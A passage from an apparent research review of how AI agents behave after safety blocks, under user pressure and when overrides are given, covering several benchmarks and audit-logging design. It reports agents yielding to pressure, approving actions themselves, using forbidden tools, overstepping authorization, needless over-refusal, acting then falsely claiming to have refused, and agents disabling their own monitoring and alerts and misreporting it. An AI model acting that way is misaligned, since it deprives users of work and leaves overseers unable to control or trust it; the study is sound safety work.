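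Each run ends at the first collapse, so these rates can only rise as a conversation goes on. Following the runs that remain is more informative. After five turns on false facts, Claude Sonnet 5 had not collapsed in 58 of 100 runs, but 20 of those collapsed over the next five turns. Of the 30 runs that survived fifteen turns, only two collapsed over the next five. The surviving runs were probably on the questions it knew best, so this doesn't prove that further insistence is harmless. GPT-5.6 Terra's collapses were spread more evenly across turns. The limits on repeated denials in Codex and Claude Code don't address this problem, because they count the agent's attempts, not the user's demands.

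User pressure is also more effective when the user adapts than when they follow a script. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on 50% of the false facts within five turns when the simulated user responded to its replies, compared with 20% when the user sent fixed follow-up messages from SYCON-Bench. Scripted tests may therefore underestimate how often models give in.

Tang and colleagues recorded which tactic the simulated user tried at each turn and whether the model's position then weakened. It weakened after 44.3% of turns with emotional appeals, compared with 25.6% for appeals to credibility, a broader category than claims of authority, and 21.6% for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model was already easier to persuade. Still, the gap is large, and it fits earlier work cited by Tang and colleagues, in which training models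 to be warm made them more likely to validate mistaken beliefs, especially when users expressed emotion.

Anger seems to work less well. In Huang and Zhang's study, two insulting messages influenced the models less than civil challenges did. So a user who swears at the agent may be less likely to get the branches deleted than one who sounds desperate. Neither study provides much evidence about the effect of threats or deadlines on their own.

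Pulipaka and colleagues tested less relentless pressure, with simulated users who each sent five messages in everyday situations involving work, family, health and money. The eight models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, gave way to unsupported pressure in 33% of the conversations designed to test sycophancy, with a range from 14% to 46%. Overall failure rates changed little when the stakes and the users' persistence increased. Because the two increased together, extra caution about serious consequences might have cancelled out the effect of extra pushing.

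All three studies measured what models say, which may not predict what agents do. A model that agrees with a false claim about traffic lights might still refuse to delete something when a user pushes it to, and an agent that promises to wait might still send the command.

### Agents asked to break a rule

Tests of customer-service agents are more relevant here because they check what the agent did. In *τ-bench* (2024), an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline while following a written company policy. Its successor, τ²-bench, includes tasks where the agent must refuse. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), success on these tasks depends on both the final state of the database and what the agent says, so an agent fails if it declines a refund and then issues it.

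*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes most simulated customers as overly cooperative and points to newer simulators that add insistence and emotional manipulation. Some tests now also vary how impatient the customer is. In *FraudBench* (2026), a caller tries to get a banking agent to do something unsafe, and the right outcome may be to refuse or escalate to a person. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls simulated users unreliable proxies for real people in tests of agents. A real customer might, for example, give up sooner than a model playing one, or know a fact that isn't in the script.

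*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on agents under pressure. It tested 12 agents in 1,072 scenarios with simulated tools, such as a building inspector's records or a shared file store. In each scenario, GPT-5.4 played a person who pressed the agent to go further than it should, for up to four turns. On average, the agents did something unsafe in 47.1% of runs. The rate was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and above 80% for Llama 3.3 70B. Several of the agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so the average is a poor guide to how the best current ones behave.

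One group of scenarios closely resembles user overrides. A user, administrator or monitor tells the agent to stop before an operation has run, and the simulated person then urges it to continue. That person is not allowed to claim falsely that the agent has permission to resume. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, agents continued in 12.3% of these runs on average. Llama 3.3 70B accounted for most of these cases, continuing in 91.0% of its runs, and Doubao Seed 1.6 continued in 24.6%. The other ten agents each continued in less than 10%, and three of them, including both Claude models, never did.

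The agents acted unsafely much more often when nobody had told them to stop. In another group of scenarios, the user pressed them to rely on a summary that contradicted the original records, and they acted unsafely about 78% of the time. A clear block may protect an agent from pressure better than a general instruction to be careful. That would be encouraging for products like Claude Code, whose denial messages are explicit.

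### Pressure or poor reasoning about authority

Giving in to an impatient user is a different fault from not understanding whose permission is needed. Jia and colleagues examined 170 unsafe runs in detail and assigned each a main cause. The most common was weak reasoning about authority (48 runs), followed by susceptibility to pressure (40), misreading the context (29) and failing to think through the consequences (26). The remaining 27 runs had other causes.

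Agents that reasoned poorly about authority often treated silence or a delay as approval. In one scenario, an agent could prepare a software release but needed a manager to approve it. The manager hadn't replied and the release window was closing, so the agent approved the release itself and started it. Pressure contributed, but an agent that understood its role would have known that the manager's silence left the decision open. The analysis included four runs in which an agent ignored an order to stop, and Jia and colleagues attributed all four to weak reasoning about authority.

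The split between causes is rough. The simulated person pressed the agent in every run, so there is no way to tell how many of the 48 agents would have failed without pressure. Llama 3.3 70B also accounted for 50 of the 170 runs, so its weaknesses strongly affect the totals.

Some of the failures are also debatable. In one run, a user asked for a list of old files and then told Gemini 2.5 Flash to remove a batch of them, and it did. The judge called this unsafe because the agent's instructions required confirmation of the exact files. A real owner might have thought the request was clear enough. Human annotators agreed with the main judge in 78.1% of comparisons and with each other in 80.0% of cases, so people also find these runs hard to classify.

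Allowing more turns modestly increased unsafe behavior. When Jia and colleagues repeated 180 scenarios on five models with a limit of ten turns instead of four, the share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. The increase was clearest in scenarios where small errors build up over many steps, from 62.9% to 80.0%. In more than half of the 170 failures, the agent had already gone wrong within its first two turns. This suggests that agents were often ready to comply almost at once, rather than after the user had gradually worn them down.

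Agents can also obey the wrong person without any pressure. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers who didn't own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of the requests and disclosed 124 email records. They refused only requests that looked obviously suspicious. A polite request would be enough to get an agent like that to delete a colleague's branch.

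In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment on obedience, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, and 26 of 40 continued to the end although the experimenter had no power to force them. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) recreated the experiment with a language model playing the participants, and 75 of 100 simulated participants continued to the end. The model was imitating people, possibly with Milgram's results in its training data, so the study is evidence that a model can reproduce human obedience, but it doesn't establish how an agent would respond to orders it was given.

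### Recognising danger without avoiding it

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent that recognises a dangerous action will avoid it. They used Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion parameters), three open-weight models whose internal workings researchers can inspect and alter. The scenarios involved code repositories, data and access rights. In each one, a stated policy prohibited an action that the agent's tools could still carry out.

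Chen and colleagues presented each scenario with two prompts. In one, the model judged the action by answering ALLOW or BLOCK, and in the other it chose its next action from several tool calls. Qwen correctly answered BLOCK but still preferred the prohibited action in 16 of 60 test scenarios. Mistral did so in 35, and Gemma in all 60.

The models' internal activity still contained information about the danger when they were choosing an action. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise prohibited actions from a model's internal activity while it was making the judgement, then applied the classifier, unchanged, to the activity while the model was choosing an action. It still worked reasonably well, with best scores of 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

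The next step was to find out whether that information controlled the choice. Chen and colleagues used two scores, both of which are lower when the model is being safer:

judgement score = log p(ALLOW) − log p(BLOCK)

action score = score of the prohibited action − combined score of the alternatives

The first score compares how likely the model is to give each verdict. The second measures how strongly the model prefers the prohibited action to all its other options. The researchers used 180 other scenarios to find, for each score, a change in the model's internal activity that would lower it. They then made these changes one at a time, at matched strength, just before the model answered.

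The change aimed at the judgement reliably pushed the models towards BLOCK but had almost no effect on their choice of action. Its effect on the action score was only 2.1% as large as that of the change aimed at the action in Qwen, 3.6% in Gemma and 1.0% in Mistral, and in Gemma it went in the wrong direction. The result was similar when the judgement and then the choice appeared in the same text. With the word BLOCK already fixed, strengthening the judgement behind it affected the choice no more than a random change of the same size.

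A model can therefore contain an accurate judgement that has little influence on its behaviour. Making it better at spotting danger, or asking it to criticise its own plans, might improve what it writes about the branches without changing whether it deletes them. User pressure could conceivably also change the model's choice without changing its judgement, but Chen and colleagues didn't include an insistent user, so they didn't test this.

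Written verdicts had much more influence. When the prompt contained a BLOCK verdict instead of an ALLOW verdict, all three models moved clearly away from the prohibited action. A safeguard's denial message might have a similar effect, because it puts the verdict into the conversation instead of relying on a judgment the model hasn't written down. But the verdict shifted the model's preference without ruling the action out, so a model that favored the action strongly enough could still favor it afterward.

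The models in this study are much smaller than the ones behind the leading agents, and the results don't show whether larger models have the same weak link between judgement and action. Chen and colleagues scored preferences among possible actions without running them, so none of the 60 cases for Gemma involved running a dangerous command. Repeating the experiment on a closed model would require its developer's help.

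Larger models may show the same gap. Tang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of four models at the moment they gave in to the user. The reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases analysed, depending on the model and the type of question. The figure was 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on false facts. This suggests that in many of these cases the model hadn't been persuaded, although written reasoning may not fully reflect how a model reaches its answer. The models were also changing what they said, not choosing tools.

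### Refusing a valid override

An agent also fails if it keeps refusing after the user has given a valid override. Jia and colleagues measured a related problem they call over-refusal, in which the agent refuses or stops even though a safe step would have moved the task forward. The table shows five of the 12 agents, each with 224 runs from a smaller set of scenarios.

| | Unsafe runs | Task at least partly completed | Over-refusal |
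|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9% | 53.6% | 17.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 52.2% | 25.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 16.1% | 62.5% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9% | 42.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.9% | 16.5% | 1.8% |

The two safest agents made more needless refusals than the others, but they completed more of their work than DeepSeek or Llama. Across all 12 agents, the safer ones tended to get more done. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had fewer unsafe runs than Claude Haiku 4.5 while refusing less, so making an agent safer doesn't always mean making it refuse more. These figures are probably weak evidence of how agents treat a valid override, because the simulated people's role was to push for unsafe actions and they weren't allowed to invent the approval the agent lacked.

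A model that resists pressure may also become worse at accepting correction. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a user's wrong answer with how often they adopted a right one. The two rates rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models, even after the researchers tried to reduce sycophancy with instructions or by altering the models' internal activity. Some of the apparent reduction in sycophancy from these methods may therefore be a general reluctance to change answers.

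Changing the training hasn't solved this. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested methods applied during and after training, and found that they often made models less likely to give in without good reason but also less willing to accept good evidence. This happened even when the researchers trained models both to resist unsupported pressure and to accept good evidence. Yielding to pressure and accepting evidence seem to rely partly on the same internal mechanisms. More selective changes to the model's internal activity, meant to separate the two, brought modest gains on one set of questions, and the gains depended on the model.

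Instructions have worked better in ordinary conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues told eight models to put accuracy first, and the rate of sycophantic failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra. None of the models broke the rule about accepting new evidence, with or without the instruction. That is a good sign, although the rule may have been too easy to follow.

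The instruction made the models colder. The rate at which Gemini ignored or distorted what users had said about their feelings and circumstances rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A longer prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth avoided this on the four models tested and still cut sycophantic failures by about half or more. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere, and they didn't test agents with tools. For a blocked agent, the equivalent would be to acknowledge the deadline, say plainly why the deletion has to wait, and offer to ask the branches' owner.

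Giving the model something to check may work better than telling it to stand firm. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested six ways of helping models resist a group of scripted peers. With all six, more resistance to wrong answers came with less openness to right ones, and the models conformed most when they had no independent way to check the answer. The pressure came from peers, but a user's insistence puts an agent in much the same position. If the agent can see that all the work on a branch is already in the main code, or that the user has approved the exact command through `/approve`, it can base its decision on that rather than on the user's tone.

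## How agents behave after a block when nobody insists

Agents sometimes go past a limit without being urged to. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, gave agents everyday tasks and found that they did something the user hadn't authorised in 19.2% of runs. Measuring the effect of user pressure requires a baseline like this. But few tests block an agent and then leave it alone. Most of the evidence comes from similar situations, in which either nobody has stopped the agent, a tool has broken, or the agent has found a reason to stop.

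### What a test can count

Suppose the classifier blocks the command to delete three branches from the server, and the user has gone home. The agent can respond in five ways.

| What the agent does next | In the repository example | Persistence? |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Leaves the branches and reports that it didn't delete them | No |
| Asks | Sends the user the names of the branches and waits | No |
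| Takes a safer route | Tidies only the local copies | No |
| Repeats the attempt | Sends the same deletion again | Usually |
| Pursues the outcome by other means | Removes the branches from the server in some other way | Yes |

A route counts as safer only if it leaves the branches on the server. Retrying is sometimes legitimate, for instance when the safeguard timed out or needed a more exact description of the target.

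The simplest measure is:

persistence rate = runs in which the agent pursues the blocked outcome ÷ runs in which it meets a block

Which of two agents looks worse can depend on whether persistence is measured as a share of blocked runs or of all runs. Suppose one agent meets a block in 10 of 1,000 runs and persists in five of them, while another meets a block in 200 of 1,000 runs and persists in 20. The first persists in 50% of its blocked runs and the second in only 10%, but the second persists four times as often across all runs. A company choosing between them needs both the rate per blocked run and the rate across all runs.

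Tests should also count attempts, because an unsafe action can fail by chance. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three models that tried to transfer $5 million when they should have held back. The transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money. A test based only on the final balance would have scored all three models as safe.

OpenAI's snapshot of Codex at work gives a small baseline from real use. The agent did not persist after any of the seven denials, but with so few cases, the true rate of persistence could be as high as about 35%.

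### Agents that exceed their instructions

Zhang and colleagues started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as completing it, and which actions the user hasn't authorised. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent read a forum, but doesn't authorise it to post from the user's account. The agent's tools allow both, and it can always finish the job without overstepping.

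They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, 6,864 runs in total. The share of runs with an unauthorised action ranged from 10.5% for one version of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one version of GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort), but the rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 16.2% to 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

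The tasks pressured agents mostly through circumstances, such as a vague request, an outdated permission, or a proper procedure that took longer than an available shortcut. Some tasks contained malicious instructions planted by an outsider. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). One of the ordinary pressures was a person without authority arguing for the action, so the overall 19.2% rate doesn't only measure what agents do when left alone.

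Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the type of work. The difference doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since agents may ask more often when a limit is easy to notice. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it made contact only after its first unauthorised action.

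Each agent also tended to overstep on the same tasks when they were repeated. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times with every agent, and 24.3% of agent-task pairs had at least one unauthorised action. If every run had independently had a 19% chance of overstepping, the figure would have been about 47%. Testers therefore learn more from new scenarios than from repeating old ones.

No safeguard blocks anything in this study, so it measures how often agents overstep before anyone stops them. Agents could well persist less often after an explicit block. In the tests with an insistent person, most agents rarely continued once someone had told them to stop.

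*Rogue* (Tien, Anand and colleagues, 2026) also studies how agents misbehave while doing ordinary computer tasks for well-meaning users. Zhang and colleagues group it with tests that score the outcome of an agent's actions rather than whether the agent had permission to take them.

### When the permitted tool keeps failing

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents do when the permitted way of finishing a task fails. Each agent has a permitted tool and a forbidden one, and its instructions name the forbidden tool and explain the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault is in the system behind the tool, which it can't fix. The agent can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool, which works. The 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI systems that spread or protect themselves,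 and all the tools are simulated.

With no added pressure, the 12 models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average. Sehwag and colleagues then sent up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about things like deadlines, financial losses or the agent's possible replacement, and the average rose to 46.9%. In another version, they gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning about it.

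| | No added pressure | With pressure | With pressure and a harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash behave almost the same without pressure but very differently under it, so an agent that behaves well when nobody insists won't necessarily do so when someone does. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

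The rise could be due to the extra turns rather than the pressure. An agent has at most 12 turns before the first message but up to 156 by the end, and the permitted tool fails throughout. If GPT-4o had a constant 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool in each of the 13 stages, it would use it in about 46% of scenarios, almost exactly the observed rate. The same calculation gives about 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, far below its actual 77.8%, so pressure probably did affect that model. For o3 it gives 25%, which is higher than its actual rate.

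More than 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden actions came immediately after a message, which suggests that the messages mattered. But GPT-4o also gave up often, and each new message got it working again, so a neutral "please continue" might have had much the same effect. Sehwag and colleagues would need a control group that received neutral messages for the same number of turns to tell whether the content of the messages made a difference.

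OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8% of scenarios when the tool's name sounded dangerous and in 59.3% when it didn't, although the instructions gave the same warning each time. When asked directly, models identified the tool as off limits in over 99% of cases. A denial message that explains the danger may therefore be less effective than its author expects if the command itself looks routine.

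PropensityBench also has a measure called persistence, but it counts how often an agent tries the permitted tool before turning to the forbidden one, so a high score is good, unlike a high persistence rate after a block.

### Agents that find a reason to stop

An agent can have a low rate of unauthorised actions because it does very little. Liu and colleagues account for this by testing agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask a question in the other. The two versions differ in a single detail, such as a missing fact, a contradictory record or a broken tool. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random would average at most 25%.

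Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Most models were better at acting than at holding back, with averages of 80.6% and 59.1%, but Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly better at holding back.

Liu and colleagues also compared what agents did with what they told the user. In the versions where agents should have held back, they did so and told the user in 59.9% of runs. In another 17.8% they held back without a clear refusal or question, and in 19.7% they went ahead. In the other 2.6% they acted and then claimed to have refused. This last outcome is rare but especially dangerous, because a user who believes the branches are still there has no reason to restore them. On tasks that involved changing something, GPT-5.1 acted and then falsely claimed to have refused in 10.1% of runs, and GPT-5.2 did so in 8.6%.

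In some tasks, the reason to stop appears only while the agent is working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had received the relevant information from a tool but continued. Claude Code's denials also reach the model as tool results. They are much more explicit than a contradictory record, but an agent that gives too little weight to tool results might discount denials too.

The tasks with a broken tool are the most similar to a block. Among the pairs where a model completed the normal version, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 held back every time an essential tool failed, while DeepSeek V3.2 did so only 31% of the time. These figures are rough because each kind of task has fewer than 40 pairs. A broken tool also differs from a prohibition, since an agent might reasonably look for a substitute when nobody has ruled one out.

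### What makes agents more willing to stop

Clear instructions about when to quit can make agents safer. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in 144 risky scenarios where the user's request left out something important. They compared ordinary instructions with two alternatives. One told the agent it could quit, and the other required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely.

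Offering the option raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. The explicit requirement raised it by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by only 0.03, but its effects differed between commercial and open-weight models. For the six commercial models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. For the six open-weight models, safety rose by about 0.15 and helpfulness also rose, by about 0.04.

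Individual models varied even more. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score more than doubled, from 1.01 to 2.22, with almost no loss of helpfulness, although it quit 72% of the tasks. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. GPT-4o's safety score rose nearly as much, but its helpfulness score fell by 0.31. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the explicit requirement, and its safety score fell slightly.

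Quitting would probably be more of a problem in ordinary work. Bonagiri and colleagues used only risky scenarios, with simulated tools designed to expose mistakes, so stopping was often the right choice. An agent that took the requirement literally could stop before almost any command, since few are certain to be harmless. After a block, a narrower instruction would make more sense: if there is no safer way to do the job, stop and tell the user what remains undone.

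Another approach is to explain the block and limit the number of retries. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) paired an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a second model that checked each action. After a block, the agent received a short explanation and could revise its proposal twice. If the checker rejected all three proposals, the task ended. The limits on repeated denials in Codex and Claude Code work similarly.

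The arrangement made little difference on 45 tasks with hidden hazards, such as a request to clear one site's browsing history when other sites' records needed to stay.

| | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Ended after retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 28 (62.2%) | 17 (37.8%) | – |
| Checker with two retries | 28 (62.2%) | 15 (33.3%) | 2 (4.4%) |

The checker turned one unsafe run into a safe one and ended another, but it also ended a run that had been safe without it. The main problem seems to have been the checker's failure to recognise danger rather than the number of retries. In a separate test, it classified 79.9% of actions correctly, but only half of the 58 from tasks with hidden hazards. A retry limit can't help when the checker never blocks the dangerous action. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan didn't try other limits, so their results can't show whether two retries are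 better than none or five.

A written rule takes even less effort. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of protections that revises itself after failures, and its sample instructions include a rule against retrying a blocked action through another tool or route. Codex gives its agent a similar instruction after a denial. SHE's full set of protections cut unsafe behaviour in tasks without an attack from 42.9% to 19.8%, and successful attacks from 34.6% to 5.5%. Agents also completed more of their work under attack.

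Qu and colleagues didn't test the rule about retries separately, so it is unclear how much it contributed. When they replaced the revised system prompt with the original, successful attacks rose to 7.0%, but unsafe behaviour without an attack stayed at 19.8%. The revisions to the prompt therefore seem to have mattered little when nobody was attacking the agent. It would be easy to test the rule by running the same blocked tasks with and without that one sentence.

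### Problems with the tests

An agent may behave differently if it suspects a test, and a capable model could well notice how odd it is that one tool always fails while a forbidden one always works. It might then avoid the forbidden tool, or it might use it because nothing real is at stake, so a test could underestimate or overestimate how often agents use forbidden tools. In PropensityBench, messages suggesting that nobody was checking the agent's actions increased its use of the forbidden tool. This is weak evidence that agents behave better when they believe someone is watching, because messages about money and deadlines also increased its use.

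Simulated tools also leave out much of what makes real decisions difficult. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated services can't reproduce every unwritten rule or informal permission in a real organisation. Their runs lasted about five minutes, with at most 35 turns, while a coding agent may work overnight and meet the same obstacle dozens of times. A developer could run a more realistic test by giving the agent a private copy of a working repository, with its real history and access rules, and blocking one action partway through a long job.

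PropensityBench counts giving up as a safe response, so an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score. The paired tasks that Liu and colleagues used avoid this problem, but none of them includes a block that someone later lifts. A test of overrides needs to include cases where the agent should go ahead after a block.

### A test with four cells

A better test would independently vary whether the alarm is true and whether the override is valid. The blocked command and the wording of the approval should stay the same. Here the agent has tried to delete one branch from the server, and someone has approved the deletion by name and acknowledged that it affects the whole team.

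| | Valid override, from the branch's owner | Invalid override, from a colleague with no authority over it |
|---|---|---|
| True alarm: the branch holds the only copy of some work | Go ahead, preferably after offering a backup | Hold, and refer the colleague to the owner |
| False alarm: all the work is already in the main code | Go ahead | Hold, and refer the colleague to the owner |

The agent needs a way to look up who owns the branch and whether its work exists elsewhere. Otherwise, the test would measure guessing.

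Existing tests best cover the case where the alarm is true and the override is invalid. The tests with an insistent person fit this case, and so, roughly, do the later stages of PropensityBench, where managers demand results without permitting the forbidden tool.

The evidence only partly covers cases where the block is a false alarm and the override is invalid. Zhang and colleagues included 101 tasks in which the unauthorised action would do no direct harm, and agents took it in 19.8% of runs. In 91 matched pairs, the rate was 20.8% without direct harm and 17.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. These tasks have no block and nobody claiming to lift one, but they show that agents overstep even when doing so would cause no direct harm.

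The closest evidence on how agents respond when a user validly overrides a false alarm comes from the half of AgentAbstain's cases in which the agent should act. These cases test whether agents do harmless work when nothing blocks them, but not whether they resume after a block. OSGuard's checker raised a false alarm when it ended the safe run, but the test had no user who could lift the block.

None of these tests covers a true alarm with a valid override, which may be the hardest case for a cautious model because the agent has to do something destructive that the owner understands and wants.

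All four cells are necessary because a simpler test can reward the wrong reasoning. Imagine an agent that ignores authority and goes ahead whenever an action looks harmless. If a test included only true alarms with invalid overrides and false alarms with valid ones, this agent would get everything right. In the full test it would get only half the cells right, the same as an agent that always goes ahead or one that never does. A single score captures the difference:

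authority effect = share of runs that go ahead with a valid override − share that go ahead with an invalid one

With equal numbers of true and false alarms, an ideal agent scores 1 and each of these three agents scores 0.

The test also needs two baseline groups, one for each kind of alarm, in which nobody replies after the block. If an agent deletes the branch in 8% of runs with no reply and 20% of runs with an invalid approval, the approval accounts for 12 of the 20 percentage points, and the agent would have deleted the branch in the other 8% of runs anyway.

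Such a test would need about 430 independent runs in each group, or roughly 2,600 across all six, to tell a 5% failure rate from a 10% one with reasonable confidence. Zhang and colleagues ran each version of their agents 286 times, and Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan used 45 tasks.

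## What must be recorded and who must be told

If a branch disappears from a shared server, the team needs to know whether anyone approved the deletion and what that person knew at the time. The approval may be recorded only in the chat and the exact command only in the server's log. A useful record of an override combines the blocked action, why it was blocked, what the user saw, who approved the override, what the approval covered, and the result.

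### A record for the repository example

Suppose the agent tried to delete three branches and the classifier blocked the command. The user wrote "just do it", the agent asked which branches they meant, and the user named two of the three.

| | Entry | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked action | 17:42. Delete old-login, old-cart and new-search from the shared server. Exact command attached. | The program that runs the agent's commands |
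| Reason | "Blocked by classifier", with no further explanation | The safeguard |
| What the user saw | The three names, the last author of each, a warning that deletion affects the whole team, and a note that new-search contains work missing from the main code | A copy of the screen text |
| User's replies | 17:43: "just do it". 17:46: "Delete old-login and old-cart from the server." | The conversation |
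| Who approved | Sam, who wrote everything on both branches | The login system and the server's history |
| Scope | Those two branches, once | The second reply |
| Result | 17:47. Both branches deleted and their last saved versions noted. new-search is still there. | The server |

The first reply belongs in the record even though it authorised nothing. Without it, someone investigating later couldn't tell that the agent had asked a question and received a better answer. The record also notes each branch's last saved version because this may let an administrator restore the branch, provided the server hasn't yet cleared the old data.

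A log can easily leave out what the user saw. Anthropic explains that the notice near Claude Code's input box gives the tool and the reason for a denial but omits the command. If the log contains only the exact command, a reader may assume that the user studied it, when the user had seen only "remove old branches". Even a copy of the screen proves only that the information was available, because nobody can log whether the user read it.

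*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) makes this point more broadly. Current logs usually cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a breakdown in human oversight, which these logs can miss. A perfect list of tool calls could show that an agent had deleted a colleague's branch without showing that the colleague had never agreed to the deletion.

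Companies have a similar problem when they try to prove that someone supervises an AI system. Many point to an organisational chart as proof, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Better evidence would name the reviewer and set out what they may decide, what makes them step in, whom they escalate to and what happened when the system misbehaved.

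A short record of blocks that nobody overrode is also worth keeping. Together with the record of overrides, it can help a company find and fix the rules that produce mostly false alarms, which would help impatient users more than an easier override.

### Why the agent should not keep the only record

The agent could write this record itself, but its account could sometimes be wrong, even if it would probably be accurate most of the time. In one of the two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, an agent was moving a program to a new system and removed its monitoring to match a reference version. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitor. A record based only on the agent's account would have shown the monitor still in place. Comparing the program before and after the move would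 have exposed the change.

An agent can make a false report like this without intending to deceive. It may lose track of its own work, especially after the software has shortened a long conversation. Liu and colleagues found false claims of refusal in only 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, but an accurate record matters most in those runs.

The agent in the other October case turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team, so a second record isn't enough if the agent can change or stop it. A log file in the project folder is a poor choice because the agent can normally edit everything there. It would be safer for the program that runs the agent's commands to write each entry before the command runs and send it to a system where the agent's account cannot edit or delete anything.

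The server's log can be misleading too. If the agent works through Sam's account, the log will record the deletion as Sam's, whether or not Sam approved it. Giving the agent a separate account solves this and lets the company restrict what the agent can delete.

### Existing logs and alerts

OpenAI can alert an organisation when its misalignment monitor finds a possible problem. The alert contains little more than an identification number, so the organisation's software has to request the details. These include a category of concern and the identification numbers of the affected request and response, which the organisation can use to find the work in its own records.

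The alerts may give little detail. The field for the reason may be empty, for instance when the customer has an arrangement under which OpenAI keeps no content. When the field is filled in, OpenAI says it contains a category description, not a transcript or a full investigation report. Some alerts may be impossible to retrieve because the underlying record is missing or incomplete. OpenAI states that the alerts are not a complete audit history, so an operator that keeps no records of its own may learn that something went wrong but be unable to find out what.

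An organisation configures the alerts separately for each API project and for its ChatGPT and Codex workspace. If one programmer uses Codex with an API key and another signs in through ChatGPT, their alerts arrive through different channels, and a company that has set up only one channel will miss the other's alerts. Only a workspace's owner can configure the workspace alerts, and personal accounts don't have them. OpenAI lists two types of alert, both for possible problems. It lists none for when a user reviews a paused chat and chooses to continue, which is the event an investigator of overrides would most want to know about.

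Claude Code gives more detail about each block. A company can have it run a small program, called a hook, every time the classifier denies a call. According to Anthropic, the hook receives the exact input of the blocked call, including the command that the on-screen notices leave out. The hook could immediately send a copy to a separate log.

When a user overrides a safeguard, a hook for denials records only the denial, so the company has to record the approval and the result another way. The hook also records nothing when no denial occurs, for example when a narrow permission rule allows a destructive command.

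Codex stores a transcript of each session on the user's computer, mainly so that the user can return to the session later. The transcript is useful for working out what "it" meant in "just do it". But the user can alter or delete the file, and so can the agent in Full access mode, which lets it edit anything on the computer. Companies can also have Codex send events, including decisions to approve or deny a tool call, to their own logging system, but they have to turn this on.

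None of these channels produces the record in the table on its own. A company would have to combine the agent program's log, the conversation and the server's history, which is much easier if all three use the same session number.

### Emergency access in hospitals

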